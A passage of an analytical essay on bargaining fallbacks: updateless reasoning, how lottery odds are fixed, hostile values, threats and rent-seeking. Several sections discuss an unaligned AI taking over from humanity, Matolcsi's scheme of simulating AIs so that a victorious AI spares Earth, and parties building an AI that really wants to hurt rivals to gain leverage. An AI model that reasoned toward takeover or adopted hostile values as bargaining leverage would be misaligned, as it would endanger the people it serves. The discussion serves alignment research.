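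A deeper objection is that rational agents should use all the information they have. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that an agent should commit in advance if it can. If it hasn't, it should choose the best action still available, because the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". A winner that reasons this way and hasn't already committed to the lottery will keep everything.

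Defenders of updateless reasoning answer that such an agent would disagree with its earlier self. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following either of the two most common decision theories would approve of paying Omega if asked beforehand, but refuse when the time comes. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against those theories. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth eating, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden. On standard decision theory, Eve accepts every piece and ends up much worse off than if she had eaten none. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say her only problem is that she can't bind herself, which is not a failure of rationality. Meacham rejects this defence. If he is right, two parties who both end up in a contest they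 would have paid to avoid may also have a reason to doubt their decision theory.

Even so, someone who isn't already updateless needs a reason to become updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) discusses several reasons, three of which are relevant to a party that has already won.

One reason could be a general commitment made in advance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests promising yourself, once and for all, to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to, out of loyalty to your past self. This promise could cover a contest that nobody had thought of when it was made. But it gives a party no reason to accept the lottery if the party first considers making the promise after winning.

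Another reason a winner might accept the lottery is that it cares about the world in which it lost, perhaps because it believes that world exists. This reason is strongest if chance decided the contest. If the result depended on a mathematical fact that neither party knew, there is no possible world in which the other side won, and it would be odd to make sacrifices for one.

The third reason is that the winner can't be sure it has really won. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applies this to a contest between humanity and an AI. If humanity wins, it could run simulations in which an AI has taken over, and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that lets humans keep Earth. An AI that takes over in reality would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it only wants more planets, giving up Earth is worthwhile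 if its chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi considers this basically the same as a deal between the worlds where humanity wins and those where the AI does. The deal appeals to people who care much more about saving Earth than about a few extra planets, but it is bad for those who value every planet equally. It also requires the AI to commit while it is still unsure whether its victory is real, because once it knew, it would have no reason to give up the planet.

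The best policy also depends on what the earlier self expected. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 only to people who would refuse to pay Omega. With these sums, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about one third. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Few factions could have foreseen all of them before a contest for the long-term future, and the winner would also have to decide how far back to place its earlier self.

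## Whether the odds and the expected values are well defined

The lottery requires each party's probability of winning and the utility each party assigns to every possible victory. The examples so far have assumed these numbers. In a real dispute, somebody would have to work them out, and it isn't always clear that there is a right answer.

### The date of the odds

Suppose two coalitions, Red and Blue, race to launch the first self-replicating space probes, and Red wins. Each cares only about its own share of the reachable galaxies and values that share linearly, so each values the lottery as much as a guaranteed share equal to its odds of winning. Those odds changed as the launch approached.

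| Date of the odds | Latest news | Red's share | Blue's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before launch | Both coalitions form, with equal funds | 50% | 50% |
| Five years before | Red hires the better engineers | 60% | 40% |
| One year before | Red's probe copies itself in a test | 75% | 25% |
| One month before | Blue's main launch site burns down | 90% | 10% |
| After launch | Red wins | 100% | 0% |

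Each row could be a good forecast for its date, but Blue gets five times as much with the odds from ten years before as with those from one month before.

When the race began, neither coalition had a reason to prefer one date to another. As Forethought points out, if both sides reason well from the same information, today's probability is their best estimate of tomorrow's. Ten years before the launch, Blue could therefore expect half the galaxies on average, whichever date the coalitions agreed on. After the launch, Blue wants the earliest date and Red wants the latest.

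Coalitions with diminishing returns would prefer an early date if they chose before knowing who would lead. With square-root utility, an even split is worth 0.71 to each. If they instead wait for a date when one of them, equally likely to be either, will lead by 90 to 10, the leader will get about 92 percent and the other 8 percent. That prospect is worth only 0.62 to each. This favours early dates but doesn't determine which one to use.

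The right date for setting the odds may depend on why the winner accepts the lottery. If Red promised to share, the natural date is when it made the promise. If Red reasons updatelessly, the relevant odds are the ones it started with, though Blue may have started at another time and with other expectations. We could also use the first date on which the two could have signed an enforceable deal, but there is no such date if nobody could have enforced a deal before the launch.

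### Whose information, and which parties

Two observers can give different odds on the same day because they know different things. Suppose the public evidence a year before the launch favours neither side. Red's engineers privately see a test result, and Blue's engineers privately find a fault in their own probe. Each finding is three times as likely if Red is going to win as if Blue is.

Each coalition then puts Red's chance at 75 percent, so they agree. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, pooling them gives odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Blue's share is therefore 50 percent based on public information, 25 percent based on what either side knows alone, and 10 percent based on what they know together.

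Pooled information gives the best forecast, but as more information is added, the forecast approaches the actual result and Blue's share approaches zero. So the lottery protects a loser only if its odds are set without some of the facts.

It is also unclear how much thinking to allow. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, a series of posts on deals between agents that can't affect each other, considers a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the coin's result is replaced by the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. You could commit yourself to paying before you work out the product, but Armstrong thinks you should just do the multiplication. Similarly, if an afternoon's work would have shown that Blue's probe could never fly, it seems odd to base Blue's share on what people believed before doing that work. But the work might have taken a century, and there is no obvious point at which a calculation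 becomes hard enough for its result to count as really uncertain.

The list of parties changes over time too. Suppose a third coalition, Green, had a 40 percent chance ten years before the launch, Red and Blue had 30 percent each, and Green has since dissolved. If Green keeps its share, somebody has to spend 40 percent of the galaxies on goals that perhaps nobody still holds. If we drop Green and scale up the other odds, Red and Blue get half each, but then Green loses everything because it failed, which is what the lottery was supposed to prevent for Blue. A coalition founded last year, meanwhile, gets nothing from ten-year-old odds, even if it nearly won.

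### Odds from before the parties existed

Some people who favour updateless reasoning would go back further, to a point where an agent doesn't yet know what its values will be. Every set of values it might have had would then get some weight. A party that never existed would have a claim on the winner, so Red would owe something to countless movements that nobody founded.

Armstrong argues against this. An agent that expects to face a counterfactual mugging gains by becoming the kind of agent that pays, because the coin might land in its favor. An agent can't do this before it exists. Once it exists, it already has its values, and a deal to promote the values it might have had would only make it worse off. Armstrong argues that if Omega told you there was an even chance you would have been born with radically different and stupid values, you would have no reason to promote them.

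There are exceptions. You might be a simulation that somebody is running before deciding whether to create you. A large group of agents might punish anyone who ignores the deal. You might also care about what happens in worlds where you never existed.

If Armstrong is right, a winner that thinks only of its own gain has no reason to accept odds from before it existed. This sets an earliest date for the lottery's odds, but the date is imprecise because factions rarely begin at a single moment. Red, for example, may have grown out of an older movement with different aims. The argument doesn't work against someone who wants Red to share because its victory was undeserved luck, since Red's existence could be luck of the same kind.

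### Chance and ignorance of a settled fact

The widest disagreement about such odds appeared in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where Matolcsi proposes a deal between the worlds where humanity wins and those where an AI does. How much humanity can offer depends on how much weight its victories have. One commenter gave the usual bargaining answer, that if Bob has a small probability p of winning a fight over a pie, he can expect to get about a fraction p of the pie.

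Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, thought humanity's share might be too small to get anything in exchange. Soares relied on the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight equal to the probability of its result. Soares argued that giving humanity a 20 percent chance of winning doesn't imply that it wins in 20 percent of the branches that start from today, because it may win in nearly all of them or in almost none, and you don't know which.

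If humanity could win only through 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, its winning branches would have a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. Soares chose this number because, at that weight, the survivors could trade away their entire universe and get the losers barely one star; he was not estimating humanity's chances.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, understood Soares's own probability of an AI takeover to be about 85 percent. The remaining 15 percent for humanity can be consistent with 2⁻⁷⁵, because the first number is a degree of confidence and the second is the share of branches in which humanity wins. If a coin has already landed under a cup, you can be 50 percent confident of heads even though there is no longer any chance involved. In the same way, you could be 15 percent confident that humanity wins in nearly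 every branch and 85 percent confident that it wins in almost none.

| | Before anyone knows which case is true | Once we know humanity is in a losing branch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity wins in 15% of branches, by chance | 15% | 15% of branches still win |
| Humanity wins in nearly all branches or almost none, already settled | 15% | Almost no branches win |

The lottery therefore gives humanity either a substantial share or practically nothing, depending on whether we fix the odds before or after learning which case is true. Greenblatt argued for making the deal before learning this. Many planets might each put their risk of a takeover at 50 percent, when more thought could show each that its risk is really either 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. Before doing that thinking, they would all want an agreement in which the lucky planets help the unlucky ones.

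Soares replied that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at age ten. Soares also distrusted any offer open only to people who don't think too hard, comparing it to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. On this view, ignoring a distant digit of π may be reasonable, but a civilisation's competence is closely connected to how it reasons about everything, including the offer.

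Another participant responded that an AI acting on humanity's behalf would carry out the deal, and that it needn't reason as badly as the people who came before it. On this view, the relevant estimate is the one based on the 85 percent risk, not 2⁻⁷⁵. This seems right for a deal that both sides would have accepted beforehand, but it doesn't help a loser whose rival insists on using everything it now knows.

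Even with quantum chance, the odds depend on the date from which events could have gone differently. Soares thought that 75 lucky events starting fifty years ago could very likely have saved humanity, because they could have changed who was born. If they started when the AI's factories were already spreading, they would almost certainly be too late. But survivors whose history split from ours fifty years ago would have many other doomed populations to help and less reason to care about ours in particular.

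Greenblatt also argued that humanity's recent odds can't be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose a takeover would be one ten-billionth more likely if Soares had never been born, and a single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether Soares was born. That event alone would then change humanity's chances by nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares still guessed that more than 75 lucky events would be needed from today, but hadn't thought about it in detail. After a private exchange with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew a separate objection, that survivors couldn't identify the right AIs to compensate.

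The distinction could determine whether Blue gets anything. If Blue's probe had a hidden flaw from the start, Blue may never have had any physical chance of winning, and a lottery based on physical chance would then give it nothing. Nobody can measure physical chances for a contest between factions, so in practice the odds have to describe what people believed. The parties therefore have to specify whose beliefs count and at what time.

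### Parties that disagree about the odds

The two sides of a contest often disagree about the odds. Suppose fighting uses up no resources, and Red and Blue each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning. With linear utility, neither accepts less than 70 percent of the galaxies, and no split can give both that much. If the lottery uses each side's own estimate, the fallback is (0.7, 0.7) and the Nash solution doesn't exist.

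A split becomes possible if each side's losses from fighting would equal at least 20 percent of the prize. It is also barely possible if both have square-root utility, because each would then accept 49 percent. If each coalition is instead too pessimistic and thinks it has only a 30 percent chance of winning, 40 percent of the galaxies remain to bargain over, even with linear utility and no losses from fighting.

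We could average the two estimates and use even odds for both coalitions. But if they could still fight, each would reject half the galaxies because it expects 70 percent from fighting. Averaging would also give both a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

Differences in belief can also create new deals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this for two players who build a machine to act for both of them. In its main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green.

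Half the cake would be worth 20 to each of them. But they can instead bet on its color, by telling the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each thinks they have a 90% chance of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy works in this way. If o is what the machine has observed, it should choose the action with the highest value of

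w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(u₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the players' starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities they gave to that observation, and E₁(u₁) and E₂(u₂) are the utilities each player expects from the action under their own beliefs. With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's utility count nine times as much as Bob's. The machine gives more and more priority to whoever predicts its observations better. A machine that kept the weights fixed would leave at least one player expecting less than 27.

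Applied to the lottery, this result is bad for losers. Suppose Red and Blue have square-root utility, each is 70 percent sure of winning, and they can find out who would win without fighting. An even split is worth 0.71 to each. If they agree instead that the winner gets 84 percent and the loser 16, each expects

0.7 × √0.84 + 0.3 × √0.16 ≈ 0.76.

Both prefer this bet. If both had thought the odds were even, the best symmetric deal would have been an even split. Their overconfidence therefore leads them to accept a bet that gives the loser 16 percent instead of 50. If their utility were linear, the best bet would give the winner everything.

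Critch assumes that each player knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows, and so on, and that neither wants to change their mind as a result. This is a strong assumption, because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior beliefs who reason correctly can't knowingly disagree in this way, even if they have seen different evidence. If Blue is as confident as Red, Red ought to wonder what Blue knows. Critch suggests that a player might give up some control over the machine in return for the other's information.

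The theorem also does not determine the starting weights, since a machine that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal too. Red and Blue would still need a fallback to choose among the possible bets, and they disagree about the odds that would define that fallback.

### Vague credences in moral theories

Most of these problems don't arise for moral theories. One person holds all the credences, so there are no rival forecasters. The natural time to fix the credences is the moment of decision, and usually no later result makes them out of date. A 40 percent credence in utilitarianism can serve as the probability in a lottery even if it doesn't predict anything.

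But few people could say whether their credence in utilitarianism is 40 percent or 45 percent. With only two options, each percentage point of credence changes the lottery's odds by one percentage point. The effect can be smaller when a good compromise is available. In the earlier example, the compromise is worth 0.7 to each theory, the fallback is a random dictator, and the weights are the credences. If the credences are equal, the compromise is certain to be chosen. If the first theory has 60 percent, its favourite option gets a 12 percent chance and the compromise gets 88 percent. By contrast, in the version of the moral marketplace without a random draw, the recommendation about pushing George can reverse when credence in a theory goes from 49 to 51 percent.

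A person might report a range instead of a single probability, such as 50 to 70 percent for the first theory. If each theory's representative insists on the end of the range that suits it, the first demands 70 percent of the budget and the second demands 50. One person's vague credence then has the same effect as a disagreement between two parties. Using the midpoint avoids this, but it assumes that the person can give precise ends for the range even though they couldn't give a precise probability.

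Another repair is to use coarse odds for both theories and factions, for example by rounding every probability to the nearest quarter. Nobody then has to decide between 70 and 75 percent, because both count as 75. This assumes that differences within a band don't matter. It removes many small disputes but leaves a few very large ones, because a small difference at the edge of a band can shift a quarter of the galaxies. A faction with 62 percent gets half of them, and one with 63 percent gets three quarters. In a contest between two parties, a faction with 12 percent gets nothing.

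### Forecasting what a winner would do

Even if the parties agree on the odds, each has to predict what its rivals would do if they won in order to value their victories. In Tomasik's evenly matched race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the compromise was worth 60 to each side and the lottery 50. The lottery's value to the welfarists was calculated by assuming that a victory for the ecologists was worth nothing to them.

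Suppose instead that the victorious ecologists would spend centuries reflecting on their values, with a 30 percent chance of coming to care about wild-animal suffering. If an ecologist victory followed by that change would be worth 80 to the welfarists, the value they place on an ecologist victory rises from 0 to 24. Their fallback is now 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 24 = 62, so they reject the compromise. They would accept it only if they thought the chance of the change was at most 25 percent. Whether they accept can therefore depend on a prediction about moral progress that nobody knows how to make.

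We could avoid the prediction, and calculate the random dictator point more easily, by assuming that winners act on the values they hold on the date of the odds. But a party that expects to learn something wouldn't want others to treat its present opinions as final, and its rivals would be bargaining over a kind of victory they don't expect.

Trade after the victory causes a further difficulty, because if the winner would honour a deal based on the lottery, that deal is part of what would follow a victory. Suppose everyone expects the winner to leave the loser 18 percent. If we use that expectation to value the victories, the fallback is the 82–18 split, and bargaining leaves it unchanged. The same is true of 60–40, 99–1 or any other efficient division. To single out one division, we have to assume that each winner ignores the agreement and takes its own favourite option. The fallback is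 then based on what winners would do if no one had proposed the lottery, even when all the parties would follow the proposal.

Forecasting is even harder when the contest is between humanity and an AI, because people may not know what the AI wants. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, so the human survivors would have trouble knowing how to pay. Matolcsi replied that they could estimate the range of goals and spread the payments across it. If there are a hundred equally likely kinds of AI, each kind receives only a hundredth of the payments, but it also accounts for only a hundredth of the cases in which an AI spares humans. The exchange rate stays the same if the humans estimate the range correctly.

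The AI's losses from sparing humans are also uncertain. It might lose only Earth. But if protecting humans delayed its expansion by a year, it would also lose the galaxies that move permanently out of reach in that time, about three by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. An offer of ten planets would more than compensate the AI for losing Earth, but would make up for very little of the loss from a year's delay.

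### Values without an expected utility

The fallback formula describes a party's preferences only if the party ranks gambles by their average utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out moral theories that don't rank gambles this way, and they note that maximizing expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

Suppose Red judges a gamble only by its worst possible result. It has an 80 percent chance of winning, but it values the lottery no more than certain defeat and will accept any share. Blue has a 20 percent chance and linear utility, so it insists on at least 20 percent. Both will therefore accept any division that gives Red up to 80 percent.

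We can't use the Nash product to choose between these divisions. All we can infer from Red's attitude to gambles is that it prefers more galaxies to fewer, so we may represent its utility by its share, the square of its share or the square root of its share, since all three give the same ranking.

| Number used for Red's utility | Red's share |
|---|---|
| Square root of its share | 27% |
| Its share | 40% |
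| Square of its share | 53% |

For parties that follow expected utility, preferences over gambles rule out two of the three. Here nothing rules them out, so the answer depends on an arbitrary choice. Lloyd's Position Maximin would avoid this because it needs only a ranking of the possible deals, but it still assumes that every party can compare those deals with the lottery.

Some values make even that comparison difficult. Suppose Blue thinks its victory has a one-half chance of producing 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of producing 4, a one-eighth chance of producing 8, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Blue's fallback would then be infinite whether its chance of winning were 1 percent or 99 percent, so its odds would have no influence and it would refuse every deal of finite value.

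A victory can also have no expected value, not even an infinite one. The standard illustration is the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the stake is 2ⁿ/n, which you win if n is odd and lose if n is even. You might therefore win 2, lose 2, win 8/3, lose 4, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

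1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms sum to about 0.69 when added in this order. If we add one gain, then four losses, then the next gain and the next four losses, and so on, they sum to 0. If we add two gains for every loss, they sum to about 1.04. We can reach any total by changing the order, and the possible results of a victory have no correct order.

If Red's prospects under a Blue victory resemble this game, the expected value of Red's fallback is undefined, even if Blue has only a 1 percent chance of winning. Red's strange values therefore make the Nash product undefined for both parties.

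If a party with linear utility is certain that the supply of galaxies is limited, such cases seem to be ruled out, since it can't do better than getting all of them. But an AI that suspects it is in a simulation, as in Matolcsi's proposal, can't be sure that the universe outside isn't vastly larger, or infinite. A moral theory can also include infinite stakes, such as eternal salvation. If its own victory is infinitely good by its standards and a rival's is infinitely bad, the lottery's expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The Nash solution's scale invariance lets it handle very large utilities but not infinite ones, because rescaling can't make them finite.

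The simplest repair is to require bounded utilities, which can't rise above some ceiling or fall below some floor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume this for the available options in their model. Every lottery then has an expected value. But a party whose values are unbounded has to give them up, and the change can weaken its position. Suppose Red and Blue have even odds and Red's utility is linear. Blue replaces its linear utility with 2y/(1 + y), where y is its share. This equals 1 when Blue has everything and stays below 2 however large the universe turns out to be. The unweighted Nash solution then gives Blue 41 percent instead of 50, because its new utility function makes it more cautious.

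A second repair is to ignore very unlikely results. When Blue's expected value is infinite, ignoring results less likely than one in a thousand reduces the value of its victory to 9 units. If the cut-off is one in a million, the victory is worth 19. The value of Blue's fallback therefore more than doubles with the change in cut-off, and nobody has a principled way to choose the cut-off.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noticed that if you play the Pasadena game many times, your average winnings will very probably be close to 0.69. This gives a reason to prefer that number to the other totals, but a weaker one when the contest for the future takes place only once.

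### An agreed arbiter

Red and Blue could also let a third party answer all these questions. For bets about moral questions, Forethought suggests that the parties choose an AI model they both roughly trust, agree on the exact question and set a date for the answer. They could require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour beforehand, and cancel the bet if it can't reach an answer. The same procedure could produce odds for a lottery and forecasts of what each side would do if it won.

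An arbiter could settle disagreements like the one in which each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, if both sides trust the arbiter more than their own judgement, or at least prefer its answer to a fight. The question must also have an answer. An arbiter can estimate how the ecologists' values might change, but the Pasadena game has no well-defined expected value, so the arbiter could only choose one arbitrarily.

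A more capable arbiter can also be worse for the loser, because an AI that examined every component of Blue's probe might conclude that Blue never had a chance, even ten years before the launch. To get useful odds, the parties would have to tell the AI which facts to ignore. Forethought notes that they would have to negotiate the choice of model and the wording. Before the race, Red and Blue could do this without knowing which wording would help them. After Red won, both would know, and Red could refuse to appoint an arbiter.

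## Hostile values, threats and efforts to shift the odds

Even with an arbiter that both sides trust, the lottery depends on what each party wants and how likely each is to win, and a party can change both. It can adopt, or pretend to adopt, values that frighten its rivals, and it can use resources to improve its odds of winning. Either tactic may get it a larger share without making anyone else better off.

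### Parties that want to harm their rivals

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. They have even odds of winning and value the resource linearly, so each expects 50 from the lottery and they split it evenly. Now suppose B also has a mild taste for making A suffer. If B won, it would take everything and do something to A that A rates at −100. B would enjoy this only as much as one more unit of the resource. The fallbacks become

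½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0 for A and ½ × 0 + ½ × 101 = 50.5 for B.

If B gets b units in a deal and leaves A alone, the Nash product is

(100 − b) × (b − 50.5),

which is largest at b = 75.25. B's share has risen from 50 to about 75 percent because of a pleasure worth one unit. Nobody gets hurt, but A gives up 25 units to avoid a gamble on being hurt.

B's share grows with the harm its victory would do to A. If A rates B's victory at −h, B receives 50.25 + h/4 units, which reaches 100 when h is 199. Scale invariance doesn't protect A, because B's share depends on how bad B's victory would be for A relative to how good A's own victory would be, and rescaling A's utility doesn't change that ratio.

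This problem came up in work on what an extremely capable AI should aim for. The AI researcher Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes that it should do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. One version settles disagreements with Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates bargain as if a random draw would decide the vote. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 percent of people would like to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth

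0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the other 99 percent. They would rather hand over the entire future, in return for not being harmed, than face the draw. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the random dictator point as a fallback.

How much the 1 percent would get depends on the bargaining rule. If they bargain as one party, everyone else bargains as another, and the pleasure of causing harm is negligible, the unweighted Nash solution gives the 1 percent about 51 percent of the resources. Weighting the parties by population share reduces this to 2 percent. But if hell were 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good, the 1 percent would get everything even with the weights.

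The agreement may also include real suffering. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a few fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and sincerely believe that all heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. They would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a high chance of a lesser one. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Value to fanatics | Value to everyone else |
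|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | 0.5 | −1 |
| Maximum punishment | 1 | −1,000 |

If the fanatics have a 1 percent chance of winning, the lottery is worth 0.01 to them and −10 to everyone else. The unweighted Nash solution is then the lesser punishment with certainty. Giving the fanatics a weight of 0.01 and everyone else 0.99 reduces this to a 12 percent chance of the lesser punishment. If the maximum punishment were ten times worse, the lesser one would be certain even with these weights. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can itself be horrific if a capable AI could devise something far worse. In Bostrom's parliament, people would suffer the lesser punishment to avoid a lottery that nobody intends to hold.

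In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that this matters less for moral uncertainty. A theory hostile to another would gain the same advantage, but it would be surprising to find someone who gave credence to such a theory, whereas among billions of people some are bound to want to hurt others. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory can gain the advantage without hostility, as the minister's insect theory did by favouring the end of all farming.

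### Pretending to be hostile

B can get the same 75 percent by pretending to enjoy A's suffering, if A believes the pretense. B's claim is about what B would do after a victory, and the deal keeps that victory from taking effect, so A never finds out whether B was lying.

A might try to test B's sincerity by offering it two units to renounce the harm permanently before they bargain over the rest. Even a sincere B would refuse, though it values the harm at only one unit, because its hostility is worth 25 units in the later bargain. A therefore learns nothing from a refusal.

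Generous parties have a reason to lie too. The party that could use only 1 percent of the resource lost most of its share because it would have been generous after winning. It could get its full 1 percent by claiming it would let the rest go to waste.

Better lie detection would expose a pretender, but it would also reward a party for becoming hostile in earnest. B could put cruel people in charge, or build an AI that really wanted to hurt A, and then invite inspection. If A did the same, each would expect

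½ × 101 + ½ × (−100) = 0.5

from the lottery, and they would again split the resource evenly. Neither would have gained anything, but a breakdown in the talks would now be a disaster for one of them.

### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg's proposed repair applies to each individual. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve, for example, unless it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approved of counting it. If the lottery follows this rule and B wins, A still loses the resource but no longer suffers the harm, so the split returns to 50–50. Pretending to be hostile then brings no advantage either.

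It is hard to decide which preferences are about whom. When ecologists, welfarists and settlers competed for the future, the welfarists rated an ecologist victory at −100 because it would preserve the suffering of wild animals. The ecologists had no wish to hurt the welfarists, so a rule about preferences concerning other factions wouldn't change the fallback. The fallback would change only if each animal counted as an individual whose approval mattered, and ecologists and welfarists disagree partly about that.

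Another possible fix keeps the lottery but lets the winner choose only options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Cederborg objects that in a population of billions there would be no such options. For example, two fanatics might define heretics differently and each find any AI that spares heretics intolerable. If everyone is a heretic by at least one of the two definitions, improving anyone's life makes things worse by one fanatic's standards.

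Replacing the lottery with majority rule would take power from a small group of fanatics and give it to any majority that agreed about everything. Cederborg describes a 51 percent majority that thinks it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Since the majority is certain to win, the minority can't stop it, however little the majority cares. With a lottery, the majority would back down to avoid the risk of the minority winning.

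Adding up utilities also rewards people with unusual preferences. Suppose the AI rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across all the options and maximizes the total. In Cederborg's example, Bob considers one option perfect and all the others equally worthless. Because his utility hardly varies, rescaling greatly increases the value of his one good option. With a trillion options, it would outweigh the objections of almost 500,000 people who each put half the options at the top of their scale and half, including Bob's, at the bottom.

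### Threats made only to bargain

Suppose instead that B would lose one unit by hurting A, but threatens to do it unless A gives up more of the resource. The lottery excludes this threat because it uses each winner's favourite option. B's favourite is to take everything and leave A alone, so A's fallback stays at 50 and the split stays even.

Other fallbacks do reward such threats. In 1953, Nash described a version of bargaining in which each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses the term "threat point" for the pair of plans at which neither party could get a better final agreement by changing its own plan. In a game Treutlein gives, the first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column, and each cell lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

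| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If each player does what is best for itself, the first chooses row 2 and the second chooses column 2, for payoffs of (3, 3). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice. But the second player can threaten to choose column 3, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6.

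| Fallback | Payoffs without a deal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat point | −3, 2 | 2.5, 4.75 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Lottery with even odds | 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

Using the threat point as the fallback leaves the first player with less than it would have had without bargaining. Column 3 has no effect under the lottery, because neither player would choose it if given control of both moves.

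Treutlein has doubts about the threat point because people often can't commit to carrying out a threat that would hurt them too, and because rational agents should probably refuse to give in to coercion. Treutlein's paper is about agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might still cooperate because they reason alike. Since they never make explicit threats, it seems even odder for threats to affect the terms of their cooperation.

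The pseudonymous writer Diffractor makes a related criticism in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. The CoCo value is a bargaining rule for parties who can pay each other. Each side's fallback is whatever maximizes the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, which encourages everyone to invent new ways to hurt each other. If you gain an option that you don't care about but your rival would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it.

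Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options can never make a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other, and the one who swerves loses. If your car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Once you have a steering wheel, the opponent can insist that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option hurts you. A driver can sensibly swerve for someone who can't turn without also swerving for someone who only threatens not to.

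One reader of the post replied that an agent free to choose its whole policy may decide to drive straight precisely because that policy benefits it. Similarly, an updateless B might adopt a policy of hurting A whenever it wins a contest, at a loss of one unit, because the policy would improve its terms in the bargain. If the lottery used a forecast of what winners would do, the forecast would include the threat, and B would get about 75 percent. To exclude the threat, the lottery has to use what B would choose if its choice had no effect on the bargain, which an outsider may find hard to determine.

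The lottery also doesn't prevent threats made outside the bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. The threat wouldn't improve her bargaining position under the lottery, since she doesn't want to mistreat animals. But if she can carry it out anyway, Bob still has to decide whether to give in.

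Forethought thinks such threats could destroy most of the value of a compromise even if people rarely carried them out. Suppose 99 percent of resources go to good uses and 1 percent to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total value is slightly negative. People with the best values might also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

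The damage from threats depends on how a moral view counts good and bad. Forethought expects that a mostly great future is still likely, even if some threats are carried out, on views where there is a limit to how good the future can be, good and bad things offset each other, and bad things don't weigh especially heavily. It expects the opposite on views where bad things weigh heavily or are added up separately from good things. Preventing threats would therefore be very valuable, but Forethought isn't sure that the parties could agree on a legal system that reliably did so, or that such a system would last. Forethought says it hasn't studied the issue in depth. There is little public writing about threats, partly because drawing attention to them could make them more common.

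### Spending to improve the odds

When shares follow the chances of winning, each party has a reason to improve its chances. In the standard model of such a contest, a party's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Esteban and Sákovics count the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking among the forerunners of research on such contests.

Let the prize be worth 100 to each of two parties. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first can expect

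100 × x / (x + y) − x.

Its best choice is to keep spending until one more unit would raise the value of its chance by exactly one unit, which happens when

100 × y / (x + y)² = 1.

The parties are in the same position, so x and y are equal and the condition becomes 100 / (4x) = 1. Each spends 25. They still have even odds, and together they have used up half the value of the prize.

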